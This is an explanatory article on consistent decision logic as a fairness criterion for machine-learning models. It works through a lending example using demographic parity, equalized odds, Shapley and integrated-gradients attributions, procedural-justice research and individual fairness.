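# Consistent decision logic as a criterion of fairness in machine-learning models

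## How a model decides, as distinct from what it decides

Consistent decision logic is a proposed criterion of fairness for machine-learning models, which lenders, employers and courts use to sort people by patterns in past data. A model's decision logic is how it gets from a person's data to a decision. The criterion requires a model to apply the same logic to similar people, whatever group they belong to. Suppose a woman, Ana, and a man, Ben, apply for the same loan. Each earns $50,000 a year and has worked for 14 years. The lender's model approves both, Ana mainly for her income and Ben mainly for his years of work.

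Most research on fairness in machine learning compares results, and the results here are equal. The difference in how the model reached them still matters to the two applicants. If both took a pay cut, Ana could lose her next loan, while Ben's chances would hardly change. It matters more to later applicants, because this lender approves a woman with a good salary and a short career but rejects a man with the same salary and career length.

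Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a similar pair of applicants, identical except for their group and both successful. Their imaginary model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They call this procedural bias and object that it gives the two groups different incentives even where the results satisfy the usual tests. They place the subject under procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made rather than its result.

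### Fair procedures in psychology

The study of fair procedure is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged simulated legal disputes and varied the procedure for settling them, work they summarised in a 1975 monograph. In *Procedural Justice*, a review of the field, Bobocel and Gosse (2015) report the main finding, that disputants thought procedures fairer, and therefore preferred them, when they could present their own evidence, even if a third party kept control of the verdict. Thibaut and Walker treated the justice of a procedure as separate from the justice of its result, since a court can convict a guilty person after a flawed trial.

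The social psychologist Gerald Leventhal worked on the allocation of rewards and resources, which is closer to lending than a trial is. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, proposed six rules by which people may judge whether an allocation procedure is fair:

- Consistency: the procedure works the same way across persons and over time.
- Bias suppression: self-interest and narrow preconceptions stay out of the decision.
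- Accuracy: the decision rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible.
- Correctability: people have a way to change or reverse a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of everyone whom it may affect.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits the moral standards that people accept.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, cites Leventhal's consistency rule as the basis for requiring that similar people receive similar reasoning as well as similar outcomes. This requirement leaves out Leventhal's other five rules. A lender could apply the same logic to everyone while using false credit files and hearing no appeals. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a plainer example, in which a coach always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers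 and so has no good reason for any of the choices. Morse, Teodorescu, Awwad and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, relate five criteria of algorithmic fairness to Leventhal's rules and warn organisations against adopting any one criterion for every purpose.

Leventhal's list was largely speculative, and he expected the weight of each rule to vary with the setting. Later studies supported much of the list. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) cites four in which consistency was the main standard, including one in which people relied mainly on consistency across people rather than over time. In Tyler's own interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, however, consistency had no significant effect on whether they thought the procedure fair. The strongest influence was how hard the authorities seemed to try to be fair.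 One explanation Tyler offers is that people may not know enough about comparable cases to judge consistency. Loan applicants are in much the same position. Ana sees her own approval letter but not Ben's file, so consistency has to be checked by someone who can examine many decisions or the model itself.

A program that runs the same way every time can still violate the consistency rule, because it can read the applicant's sex and use one formula for women and another for men. Sex is the protected attribute in this example, a characteristic on which the decision should not improperly depend. Deleting it from the data does not reliably solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about it. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation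 with being female in the United States. Although one such feature is weak evidence of a person's sex, a whole browsing history is much stronger evidence, and a model trained on it can end up computing essentially the same function as a model that has the attribute itself.

### Scores, thresholds and equal rates

A classifier is a function that takes a person's features, such as income and years in work, and returns a label, here "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a score, a number that may estimate the probability of repayment, and then approve everyone whose score is above a threshold. In training, a learning algorithm looks for the score function that best fits the known outcomes of past cases, given their features. Least squares, for instance, minimises the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past borrowers i, where f(xᵢ) is the borrower's score and yᵢ is 1 for a repaid loan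 and 0 for a default. The fit determines how much income counts, so nobody has to specify this in advance.

The best threshold depends on the losses that mistakes cause. *Classification* gives a lending example in which a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. If the score p is an accurate probability of repayment, approving a loan is profitable on average only when p > 6(1 − p), or when p is above 6/7 (about 86%).

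Ana and Ben's lender scores in points, with a threshold of 60. With income in thousands of dollars, its model amounts to two formulas:

Women: score = 2 × income + 0.5 × years − 35

Men: score = 0.2 × income + 5 × years − 8

Both applicants score 72. Now suppose that 400 women and 400 men apply, with 100 women and 100 men of each of four kinds, and that women and men of the same kind repay equally often.

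| Income ($000), years in work | Applicants in each group | Of whom would repay | Women: score, decision | Men: score, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 14 | 100 | 90 | 72, approve | 72, approve |
| 50, 6 | 100 | 60 | 68, approve | 32, refuse |
| 30, 14 | 100 | 60 | 32, refuse | 68, approve |
| 30, 6 | 100 | 30 | 28, refuse | 28, refuse |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the decision (1 means approval) and A is the protected attribute. The lender approves 200 of 400 women and 200 of 400 men, so both rates are 50% and parity holds.

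Parity alone is a weak guarantee of fairness. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses diligently in one and carelessly in the other. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) describe the extreme version, in which the company picks people from the second group at random. If the lender chose its 200 men at random, their approval rate would still be 50%.

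Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a stricter test, equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It takes account of the true outcome, Y. The lender must approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group (the true-positive rate), and the same share of those who would default (the false-positive rate). Of the 240 women who would repay, the lender approves 150, or 62.5%; of the 160 who would default, it approves 50, or about 31%. The figures for men are identical. A lottery among the men would fail the test because it would approve about half of both the good and the bad borrowers.

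When groups differ in how often they repay, the two criteria generally conflict. A group's approval rate equals its true-positive rate times the share who would repay, plus its false-positive rate times the share who would default. If 40% of the men would repay instead of 60%, the same true- and false-positive rates would give men an approval rate of about 44%, compared with 50% for women. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) adds that a single threshold for everyone typically cannot satisfy either criterion, so a lender who wants equal rates usually has to set a separate threshold for each group.

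In the table the lender meets both criteria exactly. Yet every applicant in the two middle rows, half of the total, would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the overall results. The lender's model gives men less credit for income and more for experience. Neither criterion can detect this, because both use only four counts for each group: good and bad borrowers approved, good and bad borrowers refused. Here the counts are 150, 50, 90 and 110 for both women and men. *Classification* notes that such criteria "make no reference to the inner workings of the classifier". *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) likewise notes that two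 models may reach similar figures on equalized odds by quite different decision processes.

### Dividing a score among the features

Comparing decisions applicant by applicant would pick out the middle rows of the table but miss Ana and Ben, who are in the top row, where even the scores agree. To see how their cases differ, one has to divide the 72 points among the features.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered one person's score relative to a reference point, called the baseline. A baseline is needed because the raw terms of a formula don't show whether a feature helped. Ana's income contributes 2 × 50 = 100 points to her score of 72, but every applicant has some income, and the constant −35 offsets part of that contribution. Whether her $50,000 helps depends on the income it is compared with. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain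 Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image for an image-recognition model. Loan files have no equivalent, and one common substitute is the average over all applicants.

For a linear score, one that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the attribution of feature j is then

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

where wⱼ is the weight and xⱼ the person's value. The average applicant in the table earns $40,000 and has 10 years in work. Taking each formula as a score in its own right, Ana gets 2 × (50 − 40) = 20 points for income and 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2 for years. Ben gets 0.2 × 10 = 2 for income and 5 × 4 = 20 for years. The average score in both groups is 50, and 50 + 22 gives each of them 72.

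This formula is a special case of the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their SHAP method on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the average score, which is the best guess for a person about whom nothing is known, and then reveals the person's features one at a time. Revealing Ana's income raises the expected score from 50 to 70, and revealing her years in work raises it to 72. In the reverse order, her years in work raise the score from 50 to 52 and her income raises it to 72, so income adds 20 points and years in work add 2 in either order.

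With other models the order can matter. Imagine a score of 50 points for everyone plus a bonus of 20 for applicants who have both the higher income and the longer career. One applicant in four qualifies, so the average is 55. For a person who qualifies, whichever feature comes first raises the expected score by 5, to 60, and the second raises it by 10, to 70. The Shapley value averages over all orders and gives each feature 7.5. In general,

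φⱼ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the expected score once the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that the general formula reduces to the simple one for a linear score with independent features. In that case, adding feature j to any set S replaces the feature's average with its actual value, which changes the expected score by wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ) whatever S contains. Since the fractions add up to 1, the attribution equals that change. The proof requires independence, and the simple formula no longer holds for attributions that account for dependence between features, such as a tendency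 for long careers to go with high incomes. The general formula also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software generally estimates Shapley values for complex models.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature attributions, only Shapley values have three properties together. The attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds more to the score in every combination with other features.

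*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) introduced integrated gradients, an alternative for models whose score changes smoothly with the features, such as neural networks. The method starts from local weights, which measure how much the score changes when one of a person's features changes slightly. In a linear score these are the ordinary weights, the same for everyone, but in a curved one they vary with the feature values, and the weights at a single point can mislead. Suppose a score rises by 2 points per thousand dollars of income up to $45,000 and is flat above that. At Ana's income of $50,000, the local weight of income is zero, even though her income gives her 10 points more than the average applicant's income would.

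The method therefore collects local weights along the whole straight line from the baseline z to the person x:

attribution of j = (xⱼ − zⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (z + α(x − z)) dα.

The integral is the average local weight of feature j as α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the person). Between $40,000 and $50,000, the local weight of income is 2 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1, and 1 × 10 gives the missing 10 points. For a linear score with the average applicant as baseline, the result equals the Shapley value.

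Integrated gradients always add up to the score minus the baseline score, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives it from the fundamental theorem of line integrals: each small step along the line changes the score by the sum of the local weights times the changes in the features, and these score changes add up to f(x) − f(z). The attributions also depend only on the function a model computes, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Several sets of such conditions uniquely determine the straight-line method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each set fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. How far any attribution captures a model's real logic is disputed.

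Completeness determines the total of a list but not how that total is divided. Ana's +20 and +2 and Ben's +2 and +20 both add up to 22 because the two applicants have the same score and the same baseline score. The baseline also affects how much the two lists differ. If the baseline is instead an applicant with $30,000 and six years in work, who scores 28 under either formula, Ana's list becomes +40 and +4, and Ben's becomes +4 and +40.

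## What it means to apply the same decision logic

Income adds 20 points to Ana's score and 2 to Ben's, and years in work do the reverse. A criterion of fairness needs a rule for when such a difference amounts to different logic, and for which pairs of applicants it matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, propose three definitions:

- Procedural fairness in general: the model's internal decision process or logic is free of prejudice or preference for individuals or groups due to their inherent or acquired characteristics.
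- Individual procedural fairness: any two similar people have similar decision processes or logic.
- Group procedural fairness: any two similar people from different groups have similar decision processes or logic.

The general definition is hard to apply on its own. It does not say what counts as prejudice, and read literally it would stop a lender from preferring high earners, since an income is an acquired characteristic. The individual and group definitions require consistency instead, which can take the form of a formula. For two people with features x and x′, both definitions require that

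d_Φ(Φ(x), Φ(x′)) ≈ 0 whenever d_x(x, x′) ≈ 0.

Here d_x is the similarity measure, a distance that is zero if two people's features are identical and grows as they become less alike. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues put all features on a common scale and use straight-line distance, but they expect the choice of measure to depend on the task.

Φ(x) represents the logic the model uses to decide about person x. The actual computation in most models is too opaque to compare, so Φ has to be a stand-in that people can understand, quantify and compare. The distance between two such representations is d_Φ. The sign ≈ does not specify how close to zero either distance must be.

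The individual definition covers any two similar applicants, including two women, while the group definition covers only pairs with one member from each group. The group definition is still nearly as demanding. If the model judges two similar women by different logic and some man resembles them both, it must judge him by different logic from at least one of them, which violates the group definition. The group definition is clearly weaker only where people in one group have no counterpart in the other, or where an auditor compares the two groups as wholes, as Wang and colleagues do in their test.

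### An earlier definition based on features

Wang and colleagues wrote their definitions as an alternative to one based on a model's inputs. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) define a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who consider the use of every one of its features fair. Suppose that, in a survey of ten people about lending, all ten accept income as a feature, eight accept years in work, and three of those eight also accept sex. A model that uses all three features has a process fairness of 30%, and a model that uses only income and years in work has 80%. Adding a feature can never raise the figure, because anyone who objects to the smaller set also objects to the larger one.

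People may change their minds about a feature when they learn how it affects the predictions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore added two versions of the measure. One counts the people who accept a feature if it makes the predictions more accurate, and the other counts those who accept it even if it widens the gap in errors between groups.

The researchers tried the measures on two datasets from American criminal justice. The first covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had screened with COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. It has nine features, including prior offences, the current charge, juvenile record, age, sex and race. The second covers stops by the New York police in 2011, with 30 features for predicting whether the person was carrying an illegal weapon. For each dataset, 200 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a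 website for small paid tasks, answered yes-or-no questions about every feature. The researchers deliberately left the word "fair" undefined.

The workers gave the highest ratings to features directly related to the case, such as the current charge. They rated a defendant's juvenile record lower, and sex and race near the bottom. Approval rose somewhat if a feature improved accuracy and fell considerably if it increased disparity, but the ranking of the features stayed the same. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and disparity lowered the liberal workers' ratings more.

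Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of the Florida features. Models with high process fairness were less accurate, because some unpopular features were informative. For example, the most accurate permitted model used age only when the researchers allowed the share of people who accepted every feature to fall to 45%. In both datasets, models with high process fairness also had small differences in error rates between white and non-white people. The researchers attribute this to the weak correlation between the popular features and race, and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

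Wang and colleagues object that a list of features does not show how a model uses them. Under the earlier definition, a model that receives an applicant's sex but gives it no weight has the same process fairness as Ana and Ben's lender, which uses sex to choose between two formulas. Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network on the COMPAS data, with race among its features. They found no significant difference in feature attributions between similar African-American and other defendants, although the rates of predicted reoffending in the two groups differed by about 24 percentage points. The two definitions can therefore give different results, but the example refutes the earlier one only for someone who already accepts that attributions capture the fairness of a process.

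Wang and colleagues also point out that surveys are expensive, hard to repeat for every new task and likely to give different answers in different populations, as the split between liberal and conservative workers suggests. But the survey could pick up objections that a test of consistency misses. Many people would think it unfair for a lender to use applicants' medical records, even if it applied the same formula to everyone. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted to capture privacy concerns, along with whether a feature reflects a person's own choices, how reliably it can be assessed and whether it is causally related to the outcome.

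### Four readings of "same logic"

Wang and colleagues leave Φ open in their definitions, and different choices of Φ lead to different conclusions about the same model. As an example, three lending models rate income and years in work from 0 to 10. They also receive each applicant's group, 0 or 1, as a feature s. Two applicants, one from each group, each score 6 on both income and years in work.

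| Model | Score | Approves above | Applicant in group 0 | Applicant in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × income + 0.5 × years | 5.5 | 6, approve | 6, approve |
| B | 0.5 × income + 0.5 × years, plus 1 if s = 1 | 6.5 | 6, refuse | 7, approve |
| C | income if s = 0, years if s = 1 | 5.5 | 6, approve | 6, approve |

Model A ignores the group, model B gives group 1 a bonus, and model C is a simpler version of Ana and Ben's lender. Whether they apply the same logic to the two applicants depends on the test:

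| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function for everybody | pass | pass | pass |
| Same local weights on income and years | pass | pass | fail |
| Same attributions | pass | fail | fail |
| Same decision | pass | fail | pass |

Every model passes the test of using one function for everybody. Model C's two formulas can be combined into one: (1 − s) × income + s × years. A lender that refused everyone in group 0 and approved everyone in group 1 would also pass, since "approve if s = 1" applies to all applicants. Even a list of arbitrary decisions is a function from applicants to decisions.

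Under the criterion of **same local weights**, a small change in a feature must change either applicant's score by the same amount. Models A and B meet it because an extra point of income or years adds half a point to either score. Model C does not, because an extra point of income adds a full point in group 0 and nothing in group 1. Model B's fixed bonus leaves the applicant in group 0 a point behind, but it does not alter the effect of a small change.

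**Same attributions.** Suppose that the features are independent and that their averages are 5 for income, 5 for years and 0.5 for s. Model A then gives both applicants attributions of 0.5 for income, 0.5 for years and 0 for s. Model B gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) to the applicant in group 0 and (0.5, 0.5, +0.5) to the applicant in group 1. Adding each applicant's attributions to model B's average score of 5.5 gives their scores of 6 and 7.

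Model B fails only because of the last number in each list, the attribution of the protected attribute. An auditor who compared only the attributions of income and years would pass it. Wang and colleagues keep the protected attribute in the list if the model receives it, so the bonus counts as a difference in logic under their method.

For model C, the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25, 0) in group 0 and (0.25, 0.75, 0) in group 1. Income gets 0.75 rather than the full point in group 0 because the calculation averages over the orders in which the features become known. Income raises the expected score by half a point if it becomes known before the group, since the applicant might still belong to group 1, and by a full point if it becomes known after. Integrated gradients give the same values if one treats s as a continuous feature in the combined formula.

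In model C, the group determines which feature counts, but its attribution is zero because an applicant with 6 for both features gets the same score under either formula. Anyone who checked only the attribution of the protected attribute would find nothing wrong with how the model treats these two applicants.

Model C makes the same decision for both applicants, approving them, while model B approves one and refuses the other. These results depend on the threshold and on the pair of applicants. With a threshold of 5.5, model B would approve both. If both applicants had 6 for income and 4 for years, model C would approve the one in group 0 and refuse the one in group 1.

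Checking more pairs would often reveal the problem with model C, but not always. If income and years were equal for every current applicant, models A and C would make identical decisions about all of them. The difference would show up only with later applicants whose income and years differed.

The tests are related because two applicants with exactly the same attributions, computed from the same baseline and adding up to the score, have the same score and therefore the same decision under a common threshold. The reverse does not hold, as Ana and Ben's case showed.

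By contrast, two applicants can have the same local weights but different attributions, as the applicants do under model B, or the same attributions but different local weights. The latter happens under model C when both applicants have average values, 5 for income and 5 for years. Their attributions are all zero because neither feature departs from the baseline, yet a pay rise would help only one of them. Comparing attributions can therefore miss different treatment of people close to the baseline.

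Each of the four tests corresponds to a choice of Φ in Wang and colleagues' formula. If Φ(x) is the whole function, the distance between any two people's logic is zero, so every model meets the criterion. If Φ(x) is the decision, the criterion becomes individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people. The criterion provides new information about a model's reasoning only if Φ(x) is a representation between these extremes, such as local weights or attributions. Wang and colleagues call finding such a representation the biggest challenge.

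### Which reading the published definitions adopt

The main published definitions use attributions. Wang and colleagues set Φ(x) to the list of attributions for person x, which they usually compute with SHAP because it works with any kind of model. They apply the group definition by comparing the attribution lists for similar people from the two groups.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* also compares integrated-gradients attributions for an applicant and a similar person from the other group, using the same baseline for both. It compares the decisions separately, and a model is fully fair to a pair only if both the decisions and the attributions agree. Model C approves both of the two applicants but fails this standard because their attributions differ.

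*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, by the same two researchers, uses attributions to explain one person's score twice rather than to compare two people. Each explanation compares the person with the average member of one group, counting only members with the same true outcome. The two lists of attributions should agree once they are scaled to the same overall magnitude.

Measuring attributions against each group's own average can produce a difference even in a model that ignores the group. Suppose the average income is 4 in group 0 and 5 in group 1, while the average for years is 5 in both. For an applicant with an income of 6 and 6 years, model A gives attributions of (1, 0.5) against the average of group 0 and (0.5, 0.5) against that of group 1. Scaled to length 1, these are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.71, 0.71). The difference comes from the groups' average incomes,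 because model A uses the same formula for everyone. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* raises a similar problem for matched pairs and uses a shared baseline to avoid it.

In their survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard, who also wrote both of these papers, propose a more general condition:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b).

E(X) is the explanation of a person's result, X_rel is the set of features relevant to the task, and A is the protected attribute. Among people with the same relevant features, each kind of explanation must be equally common in every group. If income and years are the relevant features and attributions are the explanations, model A satisfies the condition and models B and C violate it. Popoola and Sheppard regard existing measures as partial versions of this condition. Someone must still decide which features are relevant and what counts as an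 explanation.

### Procedures outside the model

All these definitions treat the procedure as part of the model, but *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) locates it in the process that generates the data. The paper draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which no independent standard identifies the right result, so people must actually carry out a fair procedure for the result to be just.

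Tang and colleagues divide the causal links behind the data into objectionable and neutral ones. For example, a link from an applicant's sex to their salary might be objectionable, while a link from education to salary might be neutral. In a worked example, they show that common methods for removing the influence of objectionable links also change the strength of neutral ones without justification. A model could have this fault even if it treated similar people consistently.

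Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object more broadly to how machine-learning researchers use the term "procedural fairness". They call the feature-based definition of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues "a narrow and misguided view" of the legal concept. They argue that procedural justice in law concerns the governance structures that guide human decision-makers, and that researchers should therefore study the system around an algorithm, including whether people can contest its decisions and whether those responsible for it have exercised due diligence. Carey and Wu repeat the objection in their guide to the field.

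Wang and colleagues' definitions examine more of the model than its list of features, but the same objection applies. A lender that used model A with false credit files and heard no appeals would still satisfy the definitions. Wang and colleagues cite Thibaut and Walker as part of their inspiration, but their definitions don't require giving people a chance to present evidence, which was central to Thibaut and Walker's findings.

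Other accounts of fair procedure include much that a model cannot provide by itself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises Tyler's view that people accept decisions when they experience voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and intelligible explanations. Of these, consistent logic contributes mainly to neutrality. The paper also proposes a practical test of whether a person affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

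Experiments offer some support for this wider view. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret reduced the gap. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites another study in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

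These studies measure how fair a procedure seems, however. A lender could offer polite hearings and clear letters while using model C.

One can accept Xiang and Raji's point about the name and still defend a narrower claim. Consistency is one of Leventhal's six rules, and *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) lists it as part of procedural justice, along with transparency, perceived legitimacy and autonomy. A test of decision logic can check for consistency without showing that the whole procedure is fair. The term "consistent decision logic" makes this limit clearer than "procedural fairness" does.

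A second reply is that appeals work better when someone has checked the model. Suppose model C refuses an applicant in group 1 who has 6 for income and 4 for years. An accurate explanation would be that she has too few years in work. This helps her if she accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, which researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting a decision one believes is wrong. To contest this refusal as inconsistent, the applicant would need to know that someone in group 0 with the same figures would get the loan. Like Ana, she cannot learn this from her own file, and an appeals officer who only reran model C would confirm the refusal.

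*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* states that using different reasoning for men and women is disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, even if approval rates are equal. Xiang and Raji, however, argue that disparate treatment in US law depends on discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have, and that it is unclear whether the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system. On their view, a difference in attributions would not be enough to establish disparate treatment, and a court would also have to consider what the people who built or used the model intended.

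## Individual fairness and the choice of who counts as similar

Consistent decision logic requires similar reasons for similar people. An older criterion, individual fairness, requires only similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed it as an inequality. They allow a model to decide partly by lottery, so that it gives each applicant x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome. For every two applicants x and y, the model must satisfy

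D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The similarity measure d gives the distance between the two people, and D gives the distance between their chances. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the difference between the two chances of approval. When two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version of D based on ratios, which is more sensitive to rare outcomes because chances of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point but by a factor of two.

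Without the lottery, the condition would leave a lender very little choice. Under a fixed threshold, every applicant's chance of approval is either 0% or 100%, so an approved and a refused applicant must be at least 1 apart. If a chain of applicants runs from the richest to the poorest and each is less than 1 away from the next, all of them must get the same decision. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) show more generally, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, that if the possible applicants form a continuous, connected range, the only yes-or-no rules that meet the condition approve everyone or refuse everyone.

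Ana and Ben's lender could avoid this by using a lottery for scores near its threshold of 60. It might refuse everyone below 55 points, approve everyone above 65, and raise the chance of approval by 10 percentage points for each point in between. Two applicants with 60 points would then each have a 50% chance, but one could still get the loan and the other not. According to lecture slides from Duke University, the guarantee covers people's chances, not the result of the draw.

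A model that gives everyone the same chances always meets the condition, even if its decisions are useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it, a problem that computers can solve efficiently. They expect a regulator to impose the measure d, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, rather than trusting the business to choose it. They also want the measure to be public and open to revision. The business contributes only its estimate of the loss from each mistake.

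### Agreement among neighbours

Checking every pair of applicants against a precise distance is often impractical. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced a simpler score, which they call consistency:

consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |ŷₙ − average of ŷⱼ over the k nearest neighbours of n|,

where N is the number of people and ŷₙ is the prediction for person n. If a model refuses an applicant (ŷ = 0) but approves four of the five people most like her, she contributes |0 − 0.8| = 0.8 to the sum. A score of 1 means that everyone gets the same prediction as their neighbours.

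With k = 99 and similarity judged by income and years in work, the score for the 800 applicants to Ana and Ben's lender is about 0.75. In the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, everyone has the same decision as their neighbours. In the two middle rows, which hold half of all applicants, about half of each applicant's neighbours have the opposite decision, because the lender treats women and men with the same figures differently. Each applicant in those rows therefore contributes about 0.5. If sex is added to the similarity measure, each applicant's 99 nearest neighbours become the 99 others of the same sex with the same figures. They all received the same decision as the applicant, so the score rises to 1 even though the lender has not changed any of its decisions.

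The score depends only on outputs, not on the reasoning behind them. Ana and Ben add nothing to the sum under either version of the measure, because the lender approves both of them and everyone else in their row. A lender that refused all 800 applicants would also score 1.

In *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Lee and Lim (2024) used the score, with five neighbours for each applicant, to compare human and model decisions on 870 university applications. Human admission recommendations scored 0.56 and final offers 0.60. A neural network scored 0.81 on recommendations and 0.78 on offers, and a second trained model scored about 0.75 on both. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can treat similar applicants more consistently than human experts do.

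The comparison favours the models, however, because the researchers measured similarity with BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, and their own models made predictions from the same kind of numbers. An admissions officer who responded to something in an application that was missing from BERT's numbers would count as inconsistent. The results show that people departed from this measure more often than the models did, but not whether those people had good reasons to.

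### Similar reasons imply similar scores

Consistent attributions are a stronger requirement than similar scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to a person's score minus the baseline score. For two people with the same baseline, the baseline score cancels out:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σⱼ (φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)).

A sum cannot be larger than the total of its terms' absolute values. So if the attributions of every pair of people x and x′ differ by at most d(x, x′) in total absolute value, their scores also differ by at most d(x, x′). If the score is itself the chance of approval, the model then meets the condition of Dwork and colleagues.

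The argument requires complete lists of attributions, since model B's bonus appears only in the attribution of the group, and it requires a shared baseline. Suppose that the average score is 50 for women and 40 for men, and that an auditor explains each person's score relative to the average for their own sex. A woman and a man could both have attributions of +3 and +2 although she scores 55 and he scores 45. Identical lists also no longer imply equal scores if the lists are scaled to the same length. For example, (1, 1) and (10, 10) become identical, although their scores are 18 points apart.

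Applicants with similar scores can get different decisions. Model A approves loans for scores above 5.5, so it approves an applicant with 5.6 for both income and years, who scores 5.6, and rejects one with 5.4 for both, who scores 5.4. Their attributions, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2), differ by a total of only 0.2. An auditor who has compared attributions therefore still has to compare decisions near the threshold.

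The converse does not hold, as model C and the model of Ana and Ben's lender show. Both models switch formulas according to the applicant's group, but a single smooth formula that doesn't use the group can also be a counterexample. Consider the score f(x) = ε·sin(x/ε), where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The score never changes by more than the feature x does, so it meets the condition of Dwork and colleagues if d is the difference in x. Its local weight is cos(x/ε), which falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = πε, or about 0.03 when ε = 0.01. Two applicants at these points are almost identical and both score zero, but a slight increase in x would raise the first applicant's score and lower the second's.

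With only one feature, the attribution equals the score minus the baseline score, so it changes as slowly as the score does. With two features, the attributions can change much faster than the score. Let f(x, y) = ε·sin((x − y)/ε), with ε = 0.01 and (0, 0) as the baseline. For a person at (5, 5), integrated gradients give +5 for x and −5 for y, which sum to a score of zero. For a person at (5 + πε, 5), the local weights along the line from the baseline run from 1 to −1 for x and from −1 to 1 for y. Both average zero, so the attributions are (0, 0) and the score is again zero. The two people are about 0.03 apart and have the same score, but the first has two large reasons that offset each other and the second has none.

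Few trained models are likely to look like a fine sine wave, but the examples show that a limit on how fast a score changes does not limit how fast its slopes change. A regulator who wants similar local weights for similar people therefore has to require this separately.

### Like cases alike

Someone must decide who counts as similar before either a model's reasons or its outcomes can be required to match. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) connects individual fairness with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Aristotle also described justice as a proportion, in which the ratio between two people's shares matches the ratio between their claims. Neither formula specifies which features make two cases alike or what should be proportional to what.

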